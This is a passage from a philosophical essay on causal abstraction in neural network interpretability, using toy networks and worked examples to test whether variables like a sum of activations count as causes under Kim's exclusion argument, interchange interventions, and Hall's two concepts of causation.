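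Putting S, h1 and h2 into one model causes trouble. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, discuss a case with the same structure, in which the hours someone spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24. We can't isolate the effect of more work on the person's health, because the extra hours have to come from something else. They point out that the usual causal framework doesn't cover constraints that hold by definition rather than through a mechanism that could be replaced. The equation S = h1 + h2 is such a constraint. Baumgartner's experiment is impossible because it uses three variables to describe h1 and h2, when two are enough.

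### Whether neurons are a privileged choice

Whether h1 causes the output appears to depend on our choice of coordinates, though it seems wrong that causation could depend on that. If we describe the pair by h1 and h2, changing h1 while holding h2 fixed changes the output. But h1 and S also describe the pair completely, since h2 = S − h1. In these coordinates, raising h1 from 1 to 3 while keeping S at 3 gives the pair (3, 0), and the output stays at 8. S affects the output whether we hold D, h1 or h2 fixed.

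By this measure, S is a better candidate for a cause than h1. One could reasonably object that the experiment did not test h1 fairly, because keeping S at 3 meant lowering h2 at the same time. This objection assumes that changing one neuron is a simple action and changing two together is a compound one.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia make this kind of assumption explicit. They propose first deciding which actions on a system are *elementary*, and then defining its causal structure so that each elementary action changes the mechanism of only one variable. One of their examples is a box with knobs on the front and a window showing arms and hinges. The device has four degrees of freedom, which we could describe by the horizontal and vertical position of a hinge and two angles, or in other ways. Whether a knob acts on just one variable depends on the description, and even seeing how the device works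 might not tell us which description to use.

A neural network gives us more guidance than the box. The program stores h1 and h2 separately, so we can overwrite one and leave the other alone. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that when variables refer to measurements at particular places, such as the voltage at a component, we can interpret the arrows between them as signals. The connections from h1 and h2 to the output carry something like signals, but S has no such connection.

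Many networks also apply a function to each unit separately, which gives another reason to prefer neurons. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The pairs (3, −1) and (1, 1) both add up to 2, but after ReLU they become (3, 0) and (1, 1), with sums of 3 and 2. Each unit's new value depends only on its old value, while the new sum depends on both the old sum and the old difference, so neurons give the simpler description of this step. This reason does not apply to networks that only add numbers and multiply them by fixed weights, as the toy network does.

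None of this makes neurons basic in the way the exclusion argument requires. In the standard 32-bit format for numbers with fractions, the codes for 1 and 2 differ in eight bits, so raising h1 from 1 to 2 itself involves several changes to the hardware. Janzing and Garrido Mejia also doubt that we should settle such questions by inspecting hardware. Causal models are useful largely because they leave the hardware out, and finding which voltage a knob acts on is no easier than finding how the voltages affect each other. The best argument for favoring neurons over S is that the wiring runs through them, which matters if causation requires a continuous process from cause to effect. If causation requires only that changing one thing would change another, S is as good a variable as h1.

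### One run and every run

S's being 3 is identical with the pair's being (1, 2) on one run at best, since on another run it would be identical with the pair's being (0, 3). But interpretability researchers want to know whether the network's output is S + z on *every* run, and they can't learn that from a list of separate identities.

Philosophers have raised similar objections about minds. Hannikainen (2010) argues that mental properties inherit causal powers only under stricter conditions than the usual versions of the principle suggest, and that physicalism may lead to epiphenomenalism unless multiple realizability is false. Kim also accepts that inheritance has a drawback. In the 1992 paper, he argues that science groups things into kinds by their causal powers. If different realizers of pain have different powers, the instances of pain don't form a single causal kind, even though each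 instance has effects.

This argument depends on the premise that different realizers have different powers. In the original network, all the realizers of S = 3 have the same effect on the output, so they form a causal kind. Their effects on the output differ only in the network that weights h2 by 1.1.

Kim also considers multiple realization within a single system, where one mental state can be realized by different physical states. He says the mental state's physical counterpart is then a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or". He argues that to design a system with a given psychology, we would need to control when each mental state occurs and when it doesn't, so we would need a physical condition that is both necessary and sufficient for that state. He thinks this is especially clear if we imagine building a computer. For S = 3, the condition is that the pair is (0, 3), (1,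 2), (2, 1) or (3, 0). Kim reports that Putnam dismissed such disjunctions as ad hoc, and that Jerry Fodor argued that a disjunction of very different kinds is not itself a kind.

If we plot h1 against h2, the four pairs listed for S lie on a straight line, so the list is not ad hoc. The pairs for every other sum lie on lines parallel to it. S determines which line a pair is on, and D determines where on that line it is. Multiple realization is therefore a good objection to identifying S with any particular pair, but not to identifying it with one coordinate of the hidden layer. That identity holds on every run of this network, but it does not extend to networks in general, because another network might need a different formula.

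### A variable with no working location

S is easy to identify with something in the network because the activations that fix its value are also the ones that affect the output. Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe a small circuit in which the activations that fix a high-level variable's value differ from those that affect the output.

The circuit performs the hierarchical equality task on four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. The high-level algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match and 0 if they differ, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output is 1 if B1 and B2 match, and 0 otherwise.

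The circuit also has two intermediate gates, E1 and E2. E1 compares A1 with A2, just as B1 does. E2 receives all four inputs and computes the final answer in one step. The output copies E2, and no other part of the circuit uses E1.

A one-to-one translation nevertheless turns the circuit into the algorithm. It sets B1 equal to E1, and sets B2 to 1 if E1 and E2 match and to 0 if they differ. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), for example, E1 is 1, E2 is 0 and the output is 0. The translation gives B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. This is correct because the first pair of inputs matches and the second doesn't.

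Suppose we want to set B1 to 0. The algorithm predicts that B1 and B2 will then match, so the output should change to 1. But if we write 0 into E1, the output stays at 0. According to the translation, this is because we also changed B2, which becomes 1 when E1 and E2 are both 0. To change B1 alone, we must also write 1 into E2.

On other inputs, we would have to write something else. This table shows the value that E2 needs:

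| Intervention | A3 and A4 match | A3 and A4 differ |
|---|---|---|
| Set B1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B1 to 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can't set B1 by fixing both E1 and E2 at constant values. To set B1 to 0, we fix E1 at 0 and replace E2 with a gate that outputs 1 when A3 and A4 differ. To set B1 to 1, we fix E1 at 1 and replace E2 with a gate that outputs 1 when A3 and A4 match. Geiger and colleagues conclude that whatever carries the value of B1 "cannot be simply a set of points in state space". They think we have to understand it through the operations that set it.

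We have to replace functions to intervene on S as well as on B1. If we set S to 6 while keeping D fixed, the numbers we write into h1 and h2 depend on the input, because D does. The more important difference between B1 and S is that E1, which gives the value of B1, has no effect on the output. All of the effect comes from E2, which carries no information about B1, since the first pair matches in four of the eight inputs for which E2 is 1 and in four of the eight for which E2 is 0.

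In a sense, B1 = 1 can still be identified with a set of points. B1 always has the same value as E1 under the translation, so the set consists of the states in which E1 is 1. But if B1's being 1 is identical with E1's being 1, then by causal inheritance it has the same causal powers as E1, and E1 has no causal power over the output. B1 would then be both reducible and inert, which Kim presented as alternatives.

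We could instead identify each instance of B1's being 1 with the state of both gates. When E1 is 1 and E2 is 0, this state makes the output 0. When both gates are 1, B1 is still 1, but the state makes the output 1. On the subset view, B1's being 1 has only the powers that these two states share, and they share none over the output. A defender might say that both states have the power to make the output match B2. But B2 is a relation between the same two gates, and once we know that B1 is 1, learning B2 is the same as learning E2. In the toy network, by contrast, S combines with h3, which is a separate unit.

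Identifying B1 with an operation also fails, because nobody replaces a gate on an ordinary run, so the replacement can't have caused the output. Geiger and colleagues suggest, more carefully, that when A1 and A2 are both 1, there is a sense in which the circuit represents that they match, because performing the operation that sets B1 to 1 would not change its behaviour. This is true, but it is a fact about what the circuit would do under an intervention. An interventionist may count that as enough for B1 to be a cause, but it does not identify B1 with any activation.

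B1 might also be hidden inside E2, since the circuit's description doesn't specify how E2 is built. An engineer could build it from three smaller comparison gates, one of which compares A1 with A2, and a wire inside E2 would then carry the value of B1. But because E2 gives 1 whenever an even number of its inputs are 1, the engineer could just as well build it by comparing A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, or by storing the 16 answers in a table.

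The same problem can arise with arithmetic. In the network that Geiger and colleagues used in 2021 to show the limits of probes, one hidden unit holds i + j and has no effect on the output, while another holds i + j + k and determines it. On the input (1, 2, 5), the units hold 3 and 8. If we describe them by the first unit's value and the difference between the two, the coordinates are 3 and 5. Raising the first coordinate to 6 while keeping the second at 5 means writing 6 and 11 into the units. The output becomes 11, as it should if i + j were a cause, so i + j passes the patching test in these coordinates even though it failed the ordinary one.

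We can also distinguish this variable from S by undoing part of each change. If we return the first unit to 3 and leave the second at 11, the output is still 11, so changing the first unit contributed nothing. But when we raise S from 3 to 5 by replacing (1, 2) with (2, 3), undoing the change to either unit lowers the output from 10 to 9. The change-of-coordinates argument therefore works for S only because S consists of activations that each affect the output.

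Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They recognise that many people will disagree, and attribute this to intuitions about what makes a good explanation. If a person solved the task the way the circuit does, we might not want to explain their success by saying that they represent whether the first two objects match. The exclusion problem gives a more direct reason to hesitate, because nothing in the circuit as described both carries the value of B1 and affects the output. Researchers who want to defend a variable in a trained network by identifying it with its activations therefore need to undo parts of their patch and see which parts caused the change.

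## Whether passing the test picks out one real variable

Every reply to the exclusion argument assumes that the network has the variable in question, and concerns whether that variable can be a cause. The circuit that passes the test for computing B1, even though no working part of it carries B1, shows that this assumption can be false. If variables that play no part in a network's computation often pass the test, then passing is poor evidence about causes, whichever reply to Kim is right.

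Even in the toy network, S is not the only variable that passes. Let R = h2 + h3, and let the model add y and z first and then add x. With the base (1, 2, 4) and the source (5, 1, 0), copying h2 and h3 from the source gives an output of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The model also predicts 2, because R is 1 on the source and x is 1 on the base. R scores 100% on all million pairs, just as S does, even though the network computes neither sum before the output.

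S can still be a cause, since an output can depend on many quantities. But a perfect score for S is no evidence against a rival account of the order of the steps. Maxime Méloux and others found in 2025 that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with several different parts of it. A more serious problem would be a variable that passes the test but has nothing to do with how the network produces its output.

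### The theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such variables are easy to construct if researchers may use any alignment map. Their maps redescribe each layer's activations with a one-to-one function. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of abstraction does not require rotations or even continuous functions.

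The theorem has five assumptions:

| Assumption | In the toy network | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one | There are 1,000 | True, since texts are finite strings |
| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | True of the hidden layer | Proved for random weights, ignoring rounding |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | True | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
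| The layers have room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with a coordinate to spare | True for an algorithm with one or two variables | Likely, given their size |
| The network solves the task | True | Depends on the task |

If all five hold, *any* algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which it passes every interchange intervention.

The toy network can illustrate the idea of the proof. Consider an algorithm that stores whether x is even in a variable V, then checks V against x. It outputs x + y + z if they agree and 0 if they don't. On ordinary runs they always agree, so the algorithm solves the task, but nothing in the toy network performs such a check.

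First, we give each of the 1,000 hidden states a code by writing its three activations in a row, so that (1, 2, 4) becomes 124. The new description of the layer has three coordinates, each holding the whole code, so the same state is now (124, 124, 124). We assign V to the first coordinate, because we can tell from the code 124 that x is 1 and therefore odd.

Next, we patch V from the source (6, 1, 0), whose code is 610. The coordinates become (610, 124, 124). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm predicts 0 because 6 is even and 1 is odd, so we let the combination stand for three activations that add up to 0, such as (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the source is (5, 1, 0) instead, V does not change and the algorithm predicts 7, so (510, 124, 124) can stand for (1.5, 2.5, 3). There are 999,000 such mixed combinations and infinitely many sets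 of three numbers with any given sum, so we can give each combination its own three activations, and V scores 100%.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. A single real number can encode the whole input, and because the inputs are countable but the real numbers are not, every layer has unused activations for each output.

In this example, the map stores an answer for every pair of base and source, and the network only adds up the three numbers it receives. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. By the ordinary meaning of "even", the patch is also fat-handed, since it changes h2 and h3, which have no bearing on whether x is even. This doesn't show up under the map because its first coordinate depends on all three units. Interventionists who defend S therefore cannot count a change as an intervention on S just because an alignment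 map labels it "setting S".

### Flexible maps in untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether researchers could by repeating the hierarchical equality experiments with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. Such a network can learn curved maps and undo them exactly.

With rotations as the map, the score for the two comparisons fell substantially in the network's third layer. In the original work, this kind of pattern seemed to show where the network stores a variable. With the reversible network as the map, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers, so the pattern disappeared. In equality networks with random weights, the most flexible map still scored over 80%.

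They then used Pythia, a suite of language models for studying how models change with size and training. The task was to complete a sentence in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. The high-level algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size and reached 100% on models with random weights. The smallest models scored lower after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations had become too similar for the map to extract the necessary information.

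The formal definition of abstraction already rules out models that score perfectly on the test but cannot do the task, because the algorithm must also match the network on ordinary runs. Patching a run with its own activations changes nothing under any one-to-one map, so a random model would still give its usual wrong answers whenever the base and the source were the same. The perfect scores must therefore come from pairs of different inputs. A researcher who also checks ordinary accuracy, as Sutter and colleagues did, will not mistake a random model for one that runs the algorithm. But this check does not help when a model solves the task by some other method, which is the case the theorem covers.

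The hypothesis that a variable stores the identity of the first object scored near 50% with every type of map, even the flexible ones. The 2023 study found the same result, but follow-up experiments make it less reassuring than it seemed. When the flexible map was fitted to 1.28 million examples, it never exceeded 55% even on those examples, but when it was fitted to only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on them. Among 1.28 million inputs, no two gave the same activations. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the information was probably present and the map was too small to use it. If so, the low score doesn't show that the variable was absent.

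### Crediting the wrong input

The test can give a false result even when the map is inflexible. Suppose a network has two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. Hidden unit X3 copies X1, hidden unit X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. The high-level model is a chain of three variables in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2.

A researcher tests the network only on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and matches Y1 with X2, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5. Here are the results, with one further input in the last row:

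| Input | Patch | X2, X3, X5 in the network | Y1, Y2, Y3 in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | Set X3 to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set X3 to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model matches the network in every test on the first two inputs, but in the model X2 causes an effect that X1 produces in the network, and this error shows up only in the last row.

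Adding the condition that X1 equals X2 makes the model's predictions true, but the model still misidentifies which input the output depends on. Someone who overwrote X2 to change the output would fail. The patches correctly identified X3 as the hidden unit that matters, but they did not show which input sets it, because X1 and X2 were always equal in the tested data.

The same thing can happen whenever two features are correlated in a dataset, such as a name's position in a sentence and its grammatical role. Testing more inputs can't rule it out completely, because for any finite set of inputs, we can build a second network that matches the first on the whole set but behaves differently on an input outside it.

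### A direction that works through a dormant unit

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and others identified another kind of false result, which they called an interpretability illusion. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, patching a direction can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the feature the researcher had in mind.

Two extra units are enough to produce the effect in the toy network. One is h4, the disconnected unit that holds x + y. The other, h5, is 0 on every input but feeds into the output unit with weight 2, so the output is h1 + h2 + h3 + 2 × h5. Neither unit affects the output on ordinary runs.

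Now suppose a researcher looks for S in h4 and h5 and settles on the direction halfway between them. Patching this direction sets the sum of h4 and h5 to its source value and keeps their difference as it was. With the base (1, 2, 4) and the source (5, 1, 0), the results are:

| Change | h4 | h5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Copy h4 from the source | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Copy h5 from the source | 3 | 0 | 7 |
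| Copy the direction halfway between them | 4.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| The same, then return h4 to 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 10 |

The high-level model predicts 10, so the direction passes, as it does for all million pairs. The direction gets its information about the sum from h4, which is disconnected, and its influence from h5, which carries no information. The patch joins the two by pushing h5 to a value it never has without the patch. The units h1 and h2, which determine how the output responds to x and y, still hold 1 and 2.

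Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. Geiger was also an author of the original paper. As Sutter and colleagues report it, the reply was that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating patches rather than a basic flaw in the method, and that whether they count as illusions at all depends on the definition of causation. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and others made the second point again in 2025.

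The example supports that second point. On Woodward's definition, the direction is a cause of the output, since intervening on it changes the output. This is true if it means only that an experimenter can control the output by intervening on the direction. But interpretability researchers usually want to know what produces the output on ordinary runs, and the direction contributes nothing on those runs. Undoing part of the patch reveals the difference, because the output stays at 10 when h4 is returned to 3, as the last row of the table shows.

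### Activations that no input produces

In the dormant-unit example, the patch worked by giving h5 a value that no input gives it. Many other patches also write such values, including some that give correct results. For example, the patch on the original toy network that raises S to 6 and keeps the difference h1 − h2 writes 2.5 and 3.5 into the hidden units. Across all pairs of base and source, 58% of patches that set S and keep the difference this way create activations that no input produces. Most of these activations contain fractions, and the rest contain whole numbers outside the range 0 to 9, such as −2.

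Copying the whole pair avoids this. Neither the base nor the source produced the patched state (5, 1, 4), but the input (5, 1, 4) would. Such an input always exists because the toy network accepts every combination of x, y and z. In a language model, however, activations from two different sentences may form a state that no third sentence would produce.

The fractions do no harm in the toy network, since it adds 2.5 and 3.5 just as it adds 5 and 1. But they would matter if the output unit also received four times the distance between h1 and the nearest whole number. This term would be 0 on every input, so the network's ordinary behaviour would be the same. The state (2.5, 3.5, 4), however, would now give 12 instead of 10, and S would fail a test that it passes when we copy the whole pair. So unnatural activations can make a real variable fail the test, as well as make a false one pass.

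The triviality theorem also depends on states that no input produces. In the proof, Sutter and colleagues require the map to send each new combination of coordinates to activations outside the set that the network reaches before any intervention on that layer. The map for V does this when it assigns (610, 124, 124) to (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). This construction would not work if researchers accepted only patches that end in a state some input produces. But that rule would also reject more than half of the sum-and-difference patches, which give the right answer. In a language model, where exact matches are unlikely, researchers would have to decide how close a patched state must be to a natural one.

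### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious response to the theorem is to prohibit the maps it relies on. If we allow only rotations, V fails in the toy network. Under a rotation, the effect of a patch on a plain sum depends only on the difference between the source and base activations. That difference is the same when we patch from (2, 2, 4) into (1, 2, 4) as when we patch from (4, 0, 0) into (3, 0, 0), because in both cases only h1 changes, and it goes up by one. Under any given rotation, both patches must therefore change the output by the same amount, but the algorithm with V predicts that the first lowers it by 7 and the second by 3.

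In the experiments with Pythia, the score for linear maps also rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. An eight-layer flexible map, by contrast, was nearly perfect from the start, when the weights were random, even though the 410-million-parameter model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Simpler flexible maps became sufficient as training went on, which suggests that training made the variable easier to find.

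Sutter and colleagues say these results incline them to think that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older dispute, which they consider unresolved, about whether a complex probe might memorise the answers instead of reading them from the network. In that dispute, some researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, and others proposed weighing its accuracy against its complexity.

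The test could also exclude real variables. Joshua Engels and others found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. Sutter and colleagues count this as non-linear encoding, while Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. A rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, so the finding does not refute studies that look for linear structure, as long as they allow a variable to have more than one direction.

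The best argument for linear maps is that a later layer begins by adding up activations with fixed weights, so it can easily pick up anything a linear map can find. Neuroscientists use a similar argument for the brain. The parity check in V has no such connection with the network's later steps, since the codes and the prepared answers exist only in the map. The argument makes linear encoding plausible but doesn't prove it for any particular variable. It also doesn't guard against the dormant unit, which we found with a rotation, itself a linear map.

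Some evidence for a variable needs no alignment map at all. In their follow-up on the trained equality network, Sutter and colleagues measured how close together the activations for different inputs came. This table compares inputs that agree on both comparisons with inputs that differ on at least one. The figures are average minimum distances over ten runs:

| Location | Same values for both comparisons | Different values |
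|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| First layer | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Third layer | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

At the input, the second distance is about twice the first, and by the third layer it is about 45 times as large. The network has pushed together inputs that agree on the two comparisons and kept the others apart, as we would expect if it uses the comparisons. Sutter and colleagues use the distances only to explain why their flexible map struggled to recover the first object, and the figures vary a good deal between runs. Still, the distances support the two comparisons over the first object as a description of what the trained network keeps track of.

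### The reply from Geiger, Harding and Icard

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older debate. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if running a program only requires having states that can be paired with the program's states, then almost any system runs almost any program. Many philosophers thought causal requirements would block this argument. David Chalmers, for example, required that the program's parts correspond to parts of the system with matching causal relations. The theorem shows that causal requirements are not enough to block it as long as the map can be chosen freely.

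They first treat the result as good news, comparing it with theorems showing that an agent that behaves successfully must have some matching structure inside it. The proof shows how to control a network through a high-level description, which is the kind of control Woodward expects a causal explanation to provide. The interventions are also modular, meaning that they can set one variable without disturbing the others.

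This is hard to accept for V. The recipe lets an experimenter produce an output of 0 by "setting V to even", but the experimenter could produce any output by writing suitable numbers into the hidden units. Calling the operation a change to V gives the experimenter no extra control. Geiger and colleagues recognise a milder version of the problem. They note that the required manipulations may be too complex to carry out or even work out, which might make us reluctant to accept them as explanations.

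Their second response is more persuasive. They think it would be hard to ask for more than a successful abstraction if we only wanted to explain one precisely defined set of inputs and outputs. But researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, so an algorithm should help explain the system by supporting predictions about new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike when the pictures show shapes or faces. If we explain this by saying that the child compares the members of each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. If the child fails, we should conclude that the child was not comparing things in general.

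### Prediction on new inputs

S can be used to predict what the toy network does on new inputs. The source (12, 5, 0) lies outside the original range, but the rule S = h1 + h2 still applies and gives S = 17. Patching the pair into the base (1, 2, 4) gives 21, as the model predicts. The map for V can't be used to make this prediction, because it is a table of codes for 1,000 states and has no entry for this one.

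Test inputs must differ enough from the fitting inputs to show whether a map has found a general variable. The flexible maps that scored 100% on random Pythia models were tested on sentences that weren't used to fit them. But when Sutter and colleagues fitted maps with one set of names and tested them with an entirely different set, the scores were low. The maps had therefore learned something about particular names that carried over to new sentences but not to new names. A map that had found a general variable for who gives and who receives should have scored well on the new names too.

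In 2025, Jing Huang and others tested whether locating a model's causal variables helps predict its behaviour on variants of a task where other methods of prediction could fail. They allowed only linear maps and found that it does help, according to Geiger and colleagues. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the model succeeds when it matches the unfamiliar input to the algorithm it already uses. A variable that existed only in the researchers' map would not help predict whether the model succeeds.

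Prediction cannot replace patching, however. The disconnected unit h4 predicts the toy network's output on new inputs as well as the pair does, because it always holds x + y. Nor do new inputs expose the false direction between h4 and h5. On the source (12, 5, 0), patching that direction also gives 21, since h5 is still 0 until the patch changes it. This table shows which restrictions would expose each of the false results:

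| False result | Only linear maps | Only activations that inputs produce | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, the check that the network does not perform | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| X2 credited with the effect of X1 | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed by (1, 0) |
| The direction through the dormant unit | Not exposed | Exposed | Not exposed while h5 stays at 0 |

S and R both pass under all three restrictions if the researcher copies the pair of activations. The restrictions remove variables that the network does not use, but they leave more than one set of real ones. This is enough for the exclusion problem, because the replies require only that S be a real feature of how the network produces its output, even if there are other correct ways to divide up the network's activations.

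### What to call the variable

Researchers can find a real variable and give it the wrong name. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this happens easily in the search for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. The usual method is to find an internal state, check whether it has the features that define a belief, and conclude that the model has beliefs if it does. One list of these features requires that the state be accurate, fit with other such states, occur across many topics and guide the model's output.

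Suppose a direction in a model's activations separates true sentences from false ones. In most datasets, the true sentences are also the ones that experts widely believe, so the direction might track either property. An early truth classifier fitted to affirmative sentences failed when later researchers tested it on negated ones. Friedman and Duede also mention a model that plays the board game Othello, where researchers got very different results depending on whether they classified the board by black and white or by "mine" and "yours". In these examples, as with X1 and X2, two descriptions agree on the data and only further cases can separate them.

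Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Acceptance shifts with what is at stake, whereas belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across situations. Both would guide a model's output and could occur across many subjects, so a state with every feature on the list could be either one. They say that to distinguish the two, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the model does. They want researchers to combine internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings.

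Most of their criticism is about probes, and patching answers part of it by showing whether a state affects the output. But patching a direction would have the same effect whether we called it "true" or "widely believed", if the two labels agreed on every sentence tested. The problem hardly arises for S, because the formula h1 + h2 has only one interpretation. The more a variable's name implies beyond its formula, the more a causal claim about it depends on behaviour in cases the patches did not cover.

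The opposite mistake is to rely on behaviour alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* argues that a model's inputs and outputs are not enough to show what mechanism connects them. It cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3, an early large language model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on tests of recognising that someone holds a false belief. Small changes to the questions made its performance much worse. Even a model that passed every variation might not use the same method as people.

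## Whether making a difference is enough to be a cause

Even if a variable passes the interchange test and the checks that expose false results, and has the right name, Kim could still deny that it is a cause. Interventions show at most that the output depends on the variable. In his view, a cause must also *produce* its effect, and the activations have already produced the output.

The philosopher Barry Loewer argued that nonreductive physicalists should accept the overdetermination that their view implies. According to *Kim's dilemma* (Russo 2016), Kim's answer rests on the premise that mental causation must be productive if human beings are to be agents. On this premise, a person's desire for a drink has to move her hand through something like a flow of energy or a transfer of momentum. It is not enough that her hand would have stayed still if she had not wanted the drink.

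### Dependence without production, and the reverse

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Event B depends on event A if B would not have happened without A. A produces B if A helps to bring B about. The two relations usually occur together, but either can occur alone.

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. The breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, but her throw produced it.

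In an example from Hall, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy escorts her. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's pulling the trigger, but no physical process runs from his fight to her plane. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

Suppose the enemy pilot's base had been about to order him home. Billy's shot would then have made no difference to the bombing, although the shot, the crash and Suzy's flight would all have been exactly the same. So whether the bombing depends on Billy's shot is partly a matter of what people at a distant base intended. In Hall's view, by contrast, whether one event produces another depends only on the laws and on the process that connects them.

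Hall also lets dependence hold between facts of any kind, including disjunctive ones, whereas production relates only events. That S is 3 is a disjunctive fact, true if the pair is any of the four that add up to 3. The output can depend on this fact whether or not it counts as an event, which helps the case for S as a cause. Kim's challenge is then whether S's being 3 can produce anything.

Hall agrees with Kim that production is in some sense the more central notion. People readily call Suzy's throw a cause but are less sure about Billy's shot. But Hall counts dependence as a kind of causation too, partly because of its role in explanation and decision-making.

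### Muscles

Russo rejects Kim's premise about agency by appealing to double prevention. Jonathan Schaffer had already pointed out that muscles contract by double prevention. In a resting muscle, one protein is ready to pull on another, but a third covers the places where the first would attach. A nerve signal releases calcium, which moves the third protein aside, and the muscle contracts. The calcium removes an obstacle, and the energy for the contraction was already in the muscle. If agency required an unbroken transfer of energy from decision to movement, nobody could act.

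*Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow 2023) counts double prevention as causation only if the obstacle was already in place. By that test, Billy did not cause the bombing, because the enemy had not yet begun to attack, but the calcium did cause the contraction. Nerve signals would therefore still count as causes, but they would not produce the arm's movement in Kim's sense, since no energy passes from the signal to the arm. So the neural realizer of a decision does not produce the movement any more than the decision itself does.

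### Looking for production in the arithmetic

If production distinguishes the activations from S, something in a network should count as production. The obvious candidate is the arithmetic, because the output unit adds h1, h2 and h3.

We can apply Hall's tentative analysis of production to this sum. A set of simultaneous events is sufficient for a later event if the later event would have followed even if nothing else had happened at that time. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it would have been sufficient. In simple cases, there is only one minimal sufficient set, and its members produce the later event.

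To apply this to the toy network, let a value of 0 count as nothing happening. The input is (1, 2, 5) and the output is 8. The table describes the hidden layer first by its neurons, then by the sum S, the difference D = h1 − h2, and h3.

| Description | What we keep, with the rest at 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | h1 = 1, h2 = 2, h3 = 5 | 8 |
| Neurons | h2 = 2, h3 = 5 | 7 |
| Neurons | h1 = 1, h3 = 5 | 6 |
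| Neurons | h1 = 1, h2 = 2 | 3 |
| Sum and difference | S = 3, h3 = 5 | 8 |
| Sum and difference | D = −1, h3 = 5 | 5 |
| Sum and difference | S = 3, D = −1 | 3 |

In the description by neurons, the producers are h1, h2 and h3. S can't be one of them because it can't be 3 while h1 and h2 are both 0. In the description by sum and difference, the producers are S and h3, and D contributes nothing. Hall also requires that tracing the producers back through intermediate steps lead to the same earlier events. Both descriptions meet this requirement, since both lead back to x = 1, y = 2 and z = 5.

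So the analysis gives S the same standing as the neurons once we describe the layer by S and D. Hall assumes that we can tell when a description is too disjunctive to pick out a real event, but the two sides disagree about whether the description of S is too disjunctive.

The treatment of 0 is also awkward. On the input (0, 3, 5), h1 is 0 and so counts as producing nothing, although the output would have been 12 if h1 had been 4. But a 0 stored in the computer is as real a physical state as a stored 4, and the chip typically adds it like any other number.

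### Looking for production in the hardware

The currents in the chip are a more natural place to look for production, because they form a continuous physical process. But the voltage on a transistor's control terminal lets current flow from the power supply without providing that current. If production means passing energy from cause to effect, the voltages that store h1 do not produce the output, just as the calcium that triggers a muscle does not lift the arm.

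If we relax the requirement and ask only for an unbroken chain of physical changes, the voltages produce the output. But the activations produce it only if they are identical with the voltages or share their causal powers, and defenders of S say that S is related to the activations in one of these ways.

The chain may even run through S. A chip that adds from left to right adds 1 and 2 to get 3 before it adds 5, so it briefly holds the value of S in a register. A chip that adds h2 and h3 first never holds that value. On this view, whether S is a producer could vary between two computers that run the same network and give the same result for every patch.

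The last candidate is fundamental physics. If production occurs only there, then causal powers drain out of activations, voltages and S alike.

| What production is | Do h1 and h2 produce the output? | Does S? |
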